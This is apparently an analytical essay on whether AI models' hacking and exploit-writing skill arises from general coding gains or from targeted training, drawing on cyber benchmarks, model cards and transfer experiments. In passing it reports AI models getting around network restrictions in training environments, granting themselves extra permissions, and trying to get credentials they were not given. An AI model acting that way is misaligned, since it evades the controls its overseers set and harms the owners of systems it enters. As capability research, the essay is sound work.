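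Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a newer cyber index that uses 34 cyber benchmarks and is on the same scale as the general index, which contains almost none. Subtracting a model's general score from its cyber score therefore gives an approximate residual, with a = 0 and b = 1. A difference of +5 means that the model does as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general score 5 points higher. The early version of Mythos Preview has no general score, so its difference can't be calculated. The method also forces every field to improve at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can show that one model jumped ahead in hacking, but not that models as a group are improving faster at hacking than at other work.

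Published differences in other fields suggest how large a cyber residual to expect. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra scores of 166 in general ability, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores of 164 in general ability and 167 in software engineering. Subtracting the general score from each field's score leaves residuals of +4 in mathematics and −2 in software engineering for Astra, and +3 in software engineering for Fable 5.1. But *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a general score of 166, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in. If its software engineering score stayed at 167, that revision alone would cut the residual from 3 points to 1. A cyber residual of 2 or 3 points would therefore be weak evidence.

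Software engineering may also be a better baseline than general ability for testing the inseparability claim, since the claim is that hacking skill comes with coding skill. If a model scored 164 in general ability, 167 in software engineering and 168 in hacking, its hacking residual would be 4 points against general ability but only 1 against software engineering, so its coding skill would explain most of the excess.

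### What a large residual suggests

Targeted training is the most obvious of several possible explanations for a model that hacks much better than it codes. The general benchmarks may miss an ordinary ability that attacks depend on, such as working for hours without losing track. Success at long tasks can also rise abruptly. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model's chance of completing each one improves from 90% to 95%. Its chance of completing the whole attack triples, from 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, without any practice at hacking. A straight line fitted to the raw scores of weaker models would miss this. The curved formula in the index allows for it, but only if the benchmark's difficulty estimate is right. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates are somewhat too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. In a cyber index, the same error would overrate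 the first model that succeeds.

Practice on one kind of test can produce a residual too. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Someone who used CyberGym alone for D would conclude that GLM-5.3 had far more offensive skill than its coding predicts. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored on the broader cyber index where the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. CyberGym also gives the model a description of each flaw and asks it to trigger a crash, so a high score is not evidence of bug-finding. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks.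 GLM-5.3 still has real offensive skill. In Anthropic's own tests, it could build complete exploits without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

A residual near zero doesn't rule out targeted training either, because the line only compares developers with each other. If all of them train on attack exercises, the line already includes the effect of that training. The AI Security Institute (AISI) thought that Mythos Preview was probably a byproduct of general improvements rather than "a breakthrough specific to one model", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. Similar scores from rival developers are consistent with that explanation, but also with the rivals having trained for the skill separately. OpenAI had said months earlier that it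 directly trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to find vulnerabilities.

### Saturated tests, mixed-up versions and small samples

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of a security testing firm, as saying that his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Saturated offensive tests hide the positive residual of a model that hacks better than its general ability predicts, and saturated general tests can make a mod​el's residual look positive when it isn't. Tests can also be too hard to separate models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, and that score doesn't show whether it nearly succeeded or had no chance. For its field-specific indexes, Epoch AI requires a model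 to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, because ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the attack the test requires. Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score and found that its results hardly changed with any ceiling of 50% or more.

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview came from people testing different versions under the same name. An early internal version was close to GPT-5.5 in offensive skill, and several published results refer to that one. The version Anthropic gave partners in April was much stronger. It completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Averaging the two versions' results would understate the April version's residual.

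Testers also need to give each model the same computing budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that their performance rose without levelling off as they used more computation during the attack. If one developer reports results from long runs and another from short ones, part of the residual comes from the difference in budget.

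Even with perfect tests, a dozen models are too few for a firm answer. *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, ranked 12 models on knowledge and on defense and found a correlation of 0.557 between the rankings. The 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.88, so the true relationship could be almost nonexistent or very strong. Apparent breaks in a trend are also hard to establish. When Ho and colleagues generated artificial data with no acceleration, their method for detecting accelerations still found one 38% of the time.

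## What do models trained with and without cyber tasks show?

Few developers say they have tried to limit a model's hacking skill. Anthropic has said so about three of its 2026 models, which it released within months of its strongest hacking models and put through many of the same tests. Together, the two groups form a natural experiment. An outsider can use the differences in their training almost as if Anthropic had trained the models to be compared.

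### Anthropic's statements about training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means it tried to lower the model's cyber skill without lowering its other skills. Anthropic did not say in that statement what the efforts were or whether they worked.

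Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training for the next two Opus models. When it launched Opus 5 in July, it wrote that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8 in May, in a passage that Willison quotes. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the report on abilities and risks that it publishes with each release, Anthropic gives general improvements as the likely cause of any cyber skill the model shows.

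Mythos 5, released in June, is the obvious comparison, but Anthropic has said less about how it trained that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web material, open and private datasets, and synthetic data produced by other models. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and for Mythos 5.1, a September update, use nearly the same words. In all three, neither the description of the training data nor the introduction to the cyber chapter mentions whether Anthropic trained the model on cyber tasks.

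Some of these models were not trained on cyber tasks, but it isn't clear that the others were. Mythos 5 presumably was, since it would be odd for Anthropic to advertise leaving this training out of Opus 5 if it had also left it out of Mythos 5. But that is a guess from the wording, and anyone who attributes the gap between the two models to cyber training is relying on it.

### Three models on the same tests

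Anthropic ran the following tests with its safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It must find a flaw and get as far as it can toward an exploit. A crash earns the lowest score above zero, and taking control of what the program executes earns the highest.

The Firefox test gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 found in an older version of the browser, so the model doesn't have to search for flaws itself. It tries to turn one of the crashes into a working attack on the JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs embedded in web pages. ExploitBench poses a similar task with 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with several dependent stages. Anthropic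 used nine of its challenges.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed by Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

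The scores come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closes. For Firefox, that is (131 − 22) / (221 − 22), or 55%.

The 38.5% figure for Opus 4.8 conflicts with the earlier Mythos 5 card, where Anthropic wrote that the model scored above zero on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets. In Opus 4.8's own card, Anthropic wrote that the model *failed* to score above zero on 61.5% of targets. The Mythos 5 card evidently reports the failure rate as the success rate, so 38.5% is right. The error makes the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 look like 18 percentage points instead of 41.

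### The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks in training both Opus models, yet full exploits rose sixfold on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench. Some other improvement Anthropic made between May and July apparently improved exploit development too. This is better evidence for the origin and prediction claims than any correlation across developers, because Anthropic says it was trying not to train the skill.

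The results also suggest that leaving cyber tasks out of training delayed these skills only briefly. On ExploitBench, Opus 5, which was trained without such tasks, caught up with Mythos Preview in three and a half months. Opus 5 captured an average of 10.14 of the 16 capabilities when the testing program prompted it to keep trying. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had averaged 9.90 under the same conditions. Opus 5 was still behind on Firefox, where it produced a full exploit in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

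Part of the rise may have come from newer data. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, after Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws in the test, so they could include web pages describing the flaws or the patches. The ExploitBench flaws are also public. CyScenarioBench avoids this problem because Irregular built its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, and Opus 5 improved by only 9 points there. That smaller rise is only a hint that Opus 5 had seen some of the answers to the other tests, because nine challenges give an imprecise measurement and carrying out long operations is a different skill from writing browser exploits.

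Synthetic data could have had a similar effect. If a Mythos model wrote some of Opus 5's training data, Opus 5 may have picked up habits that Mythos acquired in cyber training, even though its own training included no cyber tasks. Anthropic doesn't name the models that generated the data.

### The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close to equal on ordinary work but not on cybersecurity, which would not happen if hacking skill simply followed general competence. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many of its evaluations, and sometimes ahead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model set the state of the art on coding and knowledge-work tests such as Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, but remained behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity.

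Opus 5 scores higher on some demanding ordinary tasks and Mythos 5 scores higher on exploits. This is a double dissociation of the kind described earlier, so no single quantity can determine both scores. The pattern would be more convincing if the ordinary tasks had been chosen in advance, because with dozens of benchmarks a slightly weaker model will usually score higher on a few.

In the Firefox results, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gained partial control over the processor's state about equally often, but Mythos 5 was much more likely to go on to complete a working exploit. Partial control earns half credit, and a working exploit earns full credit. Opus 5 earned at least half credit in 218 attempts and completed the exploit in 131 of them (60%). Mythos 5 earned at least half credit in 225 and completed the exploit in 221 (98%). Opus 4.8 completed it in 22 of 172 (13%).

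Anthropic summarizes this test and OSS-Fuzz together by saying that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. The Firefox test can't support the claim about finding vulnerabilities, because the model receives the crashes at the start. Half credit on this test measures the early stages of exploit development.

OSS-Fuzz measures how well models find flaws, but scores may have reached their ceiling. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all produced a crash on between 76.7% and 80.0% of targets. Mythos 5.1 is the best of the four at exploits, with 17 complete ones on the same test, yet its crash rate of 78.7% is slightly lower than Mythos 5's. The remaining fifth or so of the targets may be beyond all four models under the test's conditions. If so, Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at finding flaws and still get a similar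 score.

The gap in exploits is unlikely to be due to chance. On Firefox the difference is 36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the attempts are independent. They aren't fully independent, since each crash category accounts for five attempts, but the dependence would have to be very strong to explain a gap that large. The OSS-Fuzz counts are weaker evidence, because two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 about one time in 20.

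Suppose the whole gap comes from leaving out cyber tasks. For the separation cost, Mythos 5 is then the original model and Opus 5 the altered one. Opus 5 keeps 4/13 ≈ 0.31 of Mythos 5's dangerous score on OSS-Fuzz, 0.59 on Firefox, and about 0.7 to 0.75 on the other two tests, and it seems to lose almost no general competence. That would refute the removal claim if the goal were only to cut exploit skill by a quarter, but not if the goal were to cut it to a fifth of its original level, as in the invented example. These results don't show how much general competence would be lost in that larger cut.

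### Network attacks without the gap

AISI tested early versions of both models on three simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and found them about equally capable. Anthropic reproduces its findings. Opus 5 completed a range called "The Last Ones", an attack on a company's network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 had done so in 6 of 10.

Neither model completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defenses such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system that only Mythos Preview has completed, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

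The ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who knows the standard techniques can make a lot of progress by exploring patiently and keeping track of what it has learned. An agent works through a large software project in the same way, so leaving cyber tasks out of training would make less difference here than in writing a new exploit for a web browser. AISI judges Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, so a developer who omitted cyber tasks to prevent this would have failed.

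CyScenarioBench seems to contradict this, because it also tests multi-stage attacks and Mythos 5 led there by 13 points. Its simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the attacker, whereas AISI's ranges record detections without acting on them. AISI also allowed 100 million tokens (fragments of text, each about a word or less) per attempt, and a large budget can help a less efficient model catch up. But one test had ten attempts and the other had nine challenges, so the disagreement may just be noise. CyScenarioBench scores can at least separate very different models, since Claude Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% of the challenges.

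### Other explanations for the gap

Mythos 5 may simply be a bigger model than Opus 5. It costs twice as much to use, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25. Price is a poor guide to size, but it is all an outsider has, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *Behold Mythos!* both list the models' parameter counts, architectures and training methods as undisclosed. A bigger model could have abilities that matter for the hardest exploits but don't show up on ordinary benchmarks.

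Results in biology offer some support for this. On Anthropic's automated tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but the company concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in the field. If Mythos 5 is also stronger in biology than its test scores suggest, its lead in exploits may not need an explanation specific to hacking. Biology is a useful control only if Anthropic treated it the same way when training both models, and that information isn't public.

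Willingness could also account for some of the gap. Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested, and a model that has learned to refuse may still do so when the classifiers around it are off. A model that gives up early on an exploit looks like one that can't write it. ExploitBench partly checks for this, because in half the runs the testing program prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped too soon. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 capabilities to 10.14, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's rose from 10.44 to 10.75. So quitting early explains only a small part of the difference on that test. The prompts wouldn't reveal a model that kept working but with less effort.

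Differences in test setup affect comparisons within the table less than comparisons across the cards. On ExploitBench, Anthropic gave all three models five attempts per flaw. It had used three in the earlier card for Opus 4.8, and that model's average moved only from 5.45 to 5.56. ExploitGym, another test in the Opus 5 card, has a more serious weakness because each model judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw, so a lenient judge would raise its own score. On that test, Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task.

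Comparing a newer pair of models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, could help settle the matter. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, produced 245 full exploits in 250 Firefox attempts. If Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, and Opus 5.5 produces far fewer exploits in the same test, size and chance become less plausible explanations because the gap will have appeared in two pairs of models.

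### The attempt to reduce skill in Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 should be the most informative model, because Anthropic tried to lower its cyber skill rather than just leaving it untrained. Thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarizes the model's card as showing general capabilities ahead of Opus 4.6's and similar cyber skill. This could mean that Anthropic had modest success in reducing cyber skill, or that the reduction failed and the model's general improvement was small.

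The comparison with Opus 4.8 is no clearer. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all general evaluations. On Firefox, full exploits rose from 1.2% of attempts to 8.8%, which could mean the reduction had worked on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 lacked it. But on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.7 got further on the hardest targets, reaching the second-highest grade on three of them. Opus 4.8 never reached that grade.

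To calculate a separation cost for Opus 4.7, an outsider would need scores from the same model trained without the reduction efforts. Anthropic may have such a model, since it described the efforts as an experiment, and experiments usually include a comparison. It is also unclear from the word "experimented" whether the released weights include the results.

### Three explanations of Mythos Preview's skill

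Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at hacking to general improvements. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence for this explanation, since it shows that exploit development can improve greatly without deliberate cyber training. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is the main evidence against it, because if general improvements were enough, Opus 5 should have been about as good as Mythos 5 at completing exploits, unless Mythos 5 has a general advantage that the benchmarks miss.

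A rival explanation is that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview targeted reinforcement learning on attack tasks. Its proponents say they are speculating without inside information. They reason that open-source software provides endless targets for attacks that a program can score. Anthropic also already had closed-off test environments for training coding agents, and hacking tests from its safety evaluations that it could have converted into training tasks. Mythos Preview's scores had risen most in hacking, considerably in software engineering and less elsewhere. Making a model larger tends to improve its skills more evenly, while a spike in one skill usually comes from training on tasks chosen for it.

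However, Anthropic denies that it explicitly trained the model for these capabilities, though this might be technically true even if the model wrote exploits during training to check patches. The uneven scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because success at long attacks can rise abruptly as a model becomes more reliable in general.

The third explanation is that the model practiced hacking during training although nobody meant it to. Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company disclosed that the model sometimes got around network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task. If training ran to 100 million episodes, that makes

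100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 successful escapes.

The model also gave itself greater permissions inside its environment, perhaps ten times as often. If training rewarded many of these episodes, it rewarded a lot of hacking. But the figure of 100 million episodes is an outsider's extrapolation from public information, rounded to the nearest power of ten. Ten million episodes would mean 1,000 escapes, and a billion would mean 100,000.

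Even 10,000 escapes might teach the model little. If it used the same trick each time, training would mostly have made it more willing to use that trick rather than more skilled. Getting out of a poorly secured test environment is also much easier than writing an exploit for a modern browser. If escapes had earned a lot of reward, they should have become common during training, although a low average over the whole of training could hide a late rise.

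Results from later models are evidence against reward hacking as the main cause of exploit-writing skill. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports how often models earned reward by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding environments, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for every earlier model tested, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits, and Mythos 5.1 is the best of these models at it. These rates cover only one kind of cheating, and the models differ in many other ways, but if cheating were the main cause, we would expect the better exploit writers to cheat more, at least roughly.

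The same card shows that training without cyber tasks can still reward attacks. Some of the environments in which Mythos 5.1 learned to operate a computer presented a login screen without supplying a password, and rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged some form of cheating or left an opening for it, and removed them from later training runs. When it tested its models on new tasks with a login screen, every production Claude model tried to get credentials it hadn't been given, in every task. Guessing passwords takes little skill, and since all the models do it, the habit can't explain why Mythos 5 writes better exploits than Opus 5. Still, "not trained on cyber tasks" describes what Anthropic intended, and the training itself may have contained more practice at attacking than that phrase suggests.

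### Training records that would decide between them

Anthropic could settle much of this using the checkpoints it probably kept of Mythos Preview. Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers normally save at intervals during training. Running the Firefox test and a hard coding test on each one would show when the model's exploit skill appeared. If the two scores rose together from the start, general improvement would be the likely cause. If exploit skill stayed low until a particular set of tasks entered the training, then rose sharply while coding did not, those tasks would be the likely cause, regardless of how Anthropic had labeled them.

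A list of the reinforcement learning tasks would help to interpret such a jump if it classified each task by what the model had to do to earn the reward. A task labeled "software engineering" gives the model practice at hacking if the reward depends on triggering a memory flaw. The list would also have to include each type of task's share of the training, because a hundred attack exercises among a million tasks mean something different from a hundred thousand.

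Outsiders would need more than the 0.01% average to test the reward hacking explanation. Anthropic would have to publish the number of escapes at each stage of training, how many different techniques the model used, and whether those episodes were used to update the weights. The explanation would be implausible if the model had used one trick ten thousand times early in training, but much stronger if it had used several hundred distinct techniques that grew more sophisticated as Anthropic closed the earlier openings.

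Records can only show correlation. To find out what caused the skill, Anthropic would need to run a training ablation. It would take one checkpoint from before the suspected tasks and train two copies for the same length of time, replacing those tasks with ordinary programming tasks for one copy. Both copies would have the same size and pretraining data and take the same tests, which removes most of the doubts about comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5. The difference between the copies' exploit scores would measure what the suspected tasks contributed, and the difference between their engineering scores would show whether leaving those tasks out made the model worse at engineering.

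## Does training in one skill carry over to the other?

Only Anthropic can run a training ablation on Mythos Preview, but anyone with enough computing power can run a similar experiment on a model whose weights are public. The experimenter trains copies of the model on different skills and checks whether a copy trained on ordinary coding also gets better at hacking, an effect called transfer.

### The transfer matrix

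The experiment needs at least four copies of one model. One copy trains on ordinary coding, one on security exercises, one on mathematics, and one on something unrelated, such as translating recipes. All four get the same amount of training, and then every copy takes every test. The recipe copy serves as a control, because almost any further training changes a model a little, for instance by improving its habit of answering in the required format. The transfer from skill i to skill j is

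T(i, j) = score on test j after training on i − score on test j after the control training

The table of all these values is the transfer matrix. Here is an invented one, in percentage points:

| Training | Coding test | Exploit test | Mathematics test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding | +10 | +6 | +2 |
| Security exercises | +3 | +12 | 0 |
| Mathematics | +2 | +1 | +9 |

Coding practice raised the exploit score by 6 points, half as much as practicing exploits did. Mathematics practice raised it by only 1, so the effect comes from coding rather than from extra training in general. A matrix like this would support the origin claim, that the dangerous skill arrived with other improvements. A gain of 0 from coding practice would count against a developer's claim that hacking skill came with coding. The prediction claim also requires the exploit score to rise with whichever ordinary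 skills developers are actually improving.

The removal claim is harder to judge from the table. The most relevant number is the 3, the gain in coding skill from security exercises. If a developer replaced those exercises with ordinary coding tasks, the model would lose no coding skill here, since coding tasks teach coding better, but it would still get half of the exploit gain. To test whether removal lasts, the experimenter would have to start with a model that had already lost the exploit skill and see whether coding practice brought it back.

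### From software engineering to hacking

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the coding row. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of open models trained for software engineering, on 323 capture-the-flag challenges ranging from high-school to professional level. The version with 32 billion weights (32B) solved 12.7% of them, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that training solved 23.2%. The 7B version solved none, while the 7B Qwen2.5 model solved 10.8%. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that the skills used in debugging do not transfer to cybersecurity.

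They then trained all four models on the same 9,464 worked examples of capture-the-flag challenges, and the gap nearly disappeared.

| Model | Solved before security training | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

If the software engineering training had damaged the models' ability to hack, a short course of security training probably wouldn't have repaired it so completely. More likely, the models had become so used to one kind of task that they handled any other badly. Zhuo and colleagues saw the 7B model fail to follow basic instructions. But the software engineering training gave the models no head start, which counts against the idea that coding practice builds hacking skill, at least in models of this size.

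The Qwen2.5 models may not be the right comparison. SWE-agent-LM descends from the coding version of Qwen2.5, but *Cyber-Zero* labels the comparison models as the general version. A companion paper by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, lists the same scores for the coding version. If the companion paper is right, the table compares models before and after software engineering training. Otherwise, the models also started from different versions of Qwen2.5.

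Transfer can also be limited within hacking itself. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that skill at analyzing source code does not reliably carry over to targets without source code. Attackers often have only the compiled program. Ordinary coding practice would probably help least with these targets, because compiling removes most of the names and structure that help a programmer.

### Practice at security exercises

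Training directly on security exercises raises scores on similar exercises. In *Cyber-Zero*, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 22.0% to 33.4%. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, Zhuo and colleagues trained the same model on only 486 successful attempts by other models, and it reached 31.9%.

An outsider would most like to know how training affected these models' coding, but the main results in both papers are capture-the-flag scores, so that part of the matrix is empty. Zhuo and colleagues did notice a hint that coding improved. After training, the models were better at reading messy program output and at making progress without getting stuck, which would help with any long programming task. Some of the apparent gain in hacking may therefore be a gain in general competence.

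Models have learned narrower skills from other security exercises. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to find flags hidden with obscure features of the Unix operating system, such as a file's extended attributes. They argue that this knowledge is separable from programming, because someone fluent in Python may not know that such attributes exist. They ran the training once on the original model and once after briefly training it on the expected answer format.

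| Test | Original model | Trained from original | Trained after format course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding techniques kept out of training | 11.6% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| InterCode-CTF, 100 outside security challenges | 23% | 32% | 23% |
| File-system tasks, average score from 0 to 1 | 0.536 | 0.581 | 0.469 |

The run that improved most at finding hidden flags gained nothing on the outside challenges and got worse at ordinary file-system tasks. The other run gained 9 points on the outside challenges, but that could be luck, because the test had only 100 tasks and Bradway and colleagues did each run only once. So security practice doesn't transfer reliably even to other security exercises, and a brief lesson in formatting can change the result. A transfer study with one run per row would be hard to trust.

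### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI did a larger experiment of this kind before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in hacking and biology, to find out what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing time might achieve. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

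The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's solutions and several ways of using more computation per task, but none of these methods added more than 4 points.

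Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had nothing to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned a promising approach too early. It already had extensive training as an agent, so they were not surprised that security exercises added little. If they are right, the model's hacking was limited by its general competence, and a developer who improved that competence would get better hacking as a side effect, as the prediction claim says.

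However, the course had only 264 challenges, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Its weak result doesn't show that a larger course would fail.

Biology scores rose much more than hacking scores, mostly because the model was trained to comply with requests and use a web browser, rather than because it gained new skill in biology. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Neither kind of training helped with hacking, since the model had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. A transfer matrix for biology therefore has to start from a version that doesn't refuse, and keep the tools the same throughout, or the training will seem to create knowledge that the model already had. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b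 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field even after this training.

### Mathematics, office work and the neutral control

Researchers have tested many more combinations of ordinary skills. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six fields. The model improved substantially at mathematics, coding and science when it trained in another field, but it improved at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mainly through direct practice. The paper's explanation is that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost anything can draw that knowledge out.

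The same explanation might apply to hacking, which isn't one of the six fields. Finding vulnerabilities could be like mathematics and coding, because the web has many security advisories and patches. Complete exploits for modern browsers are rarer, so developing exploits might be more like the logic puzzles and need direct practice. If so, a copy trained on coding would improve much more at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

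*Breaking Barriers* (2025) likewise found transfer between mathematics and code, but little from these structured fields to unstructured ones. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or slightly raised the coding and general reasoning scores of two small models. If training on mathematics improves coding, it may improve hacking too. An experimenter who left out the copy trained on mathematics could then mistake a general effect for a special link between coding and hacking.

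A neutral control is also hard to find. Even office work may not qualify, since *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training on it raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro. That result comes from one model and one training run, with no comparison copy given the same amount of training on software engineering. If the result is confirmed, using office work as the control would make every other kind of training look less useful for coding than it is. It would also mean that coding practice helps with hacking partly by building general habits, such as checking one's work and keeping track of a long task.

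### Training that mixes everything

Developers of large models usually train on many skills at once, so the results can't show which part of the training caused which gain. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes its training mix in unusual detail. Of the reinforcement learning tasks, 68% were coding and 4% were cybersecurity, with the rest divided among tool use, design and following long contexts. The larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored far higher than its predecessor on nearly every test. Its score rose from 19.0 to 71.9 on the software engineering test DeepSWE, from 40.0 to 94.0 on CyberGym, and from 0.2 to 17.8 on ExploitGym.

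A defender of the origin claim could cite the 68%, and a critic could cite the 4%. Even 4% can be a lot of practice, since each training step used about 25,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 of them at security tasks. Xiaomi also changed other parts of the training between the two generations, which could explain some of the gains.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) has the same problem. Reinforcement learning raised scores on two tests of security analysis by 5.8 and 9.7 points and mostly preserved general scores, but the training data combined security, mathematics and instruction-following. The tests also measured knowledge of threats and weaknesses, not the ability to carry out attacks.

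Xiaomi has published training environments, its training software and a 9B model to use with them. An outsider could train one copy of the model on the coding environments alone and measure its exploit score, which is the missing result that matters most for the origin claim.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Results from a 9B model may not hold for a frontier model, though. Small models do so badly on most hacking tests that real transfer could go unnoticed. Before any security training, Qwen3-8B solved 3 of the 192 university-level challenges in *Cyber-Zero* (1.6%). If coding practice had doubled that score, the model would have solved three more, which is hard to tell from chance. Tests on small models can also overstate transfer, because these models still lack many basic habits. Any practice that teaches a model to use a terminal properly will raise its hacking score.

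The effect of training can also depend on model size. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the 8B and 14B models each gained 5.6 points and the 32B model gained 9.9. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash has less than a third as many weights as the larger Pro model. Flash came within 4 points of Pro on DeepSWE and slightly beat it on CyberGym, but scored 6.0 on ExploitGym to Pro's 17.8. A study that used only Flash would have underestimated how much this training recipe improved Pro's exploit development.

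The usual tests also contain few tasks close to exploit development. Only 42 of the 323 challenges in *Cyber-Zero* involve taking control of a running program, which is the closest category. Most of the others are about cryptography, reverse engineering or miscellaneous puzzles. This may partly explain why coding practice did not seem to improve hacking in these small models, while exploit scores rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 even though Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both.

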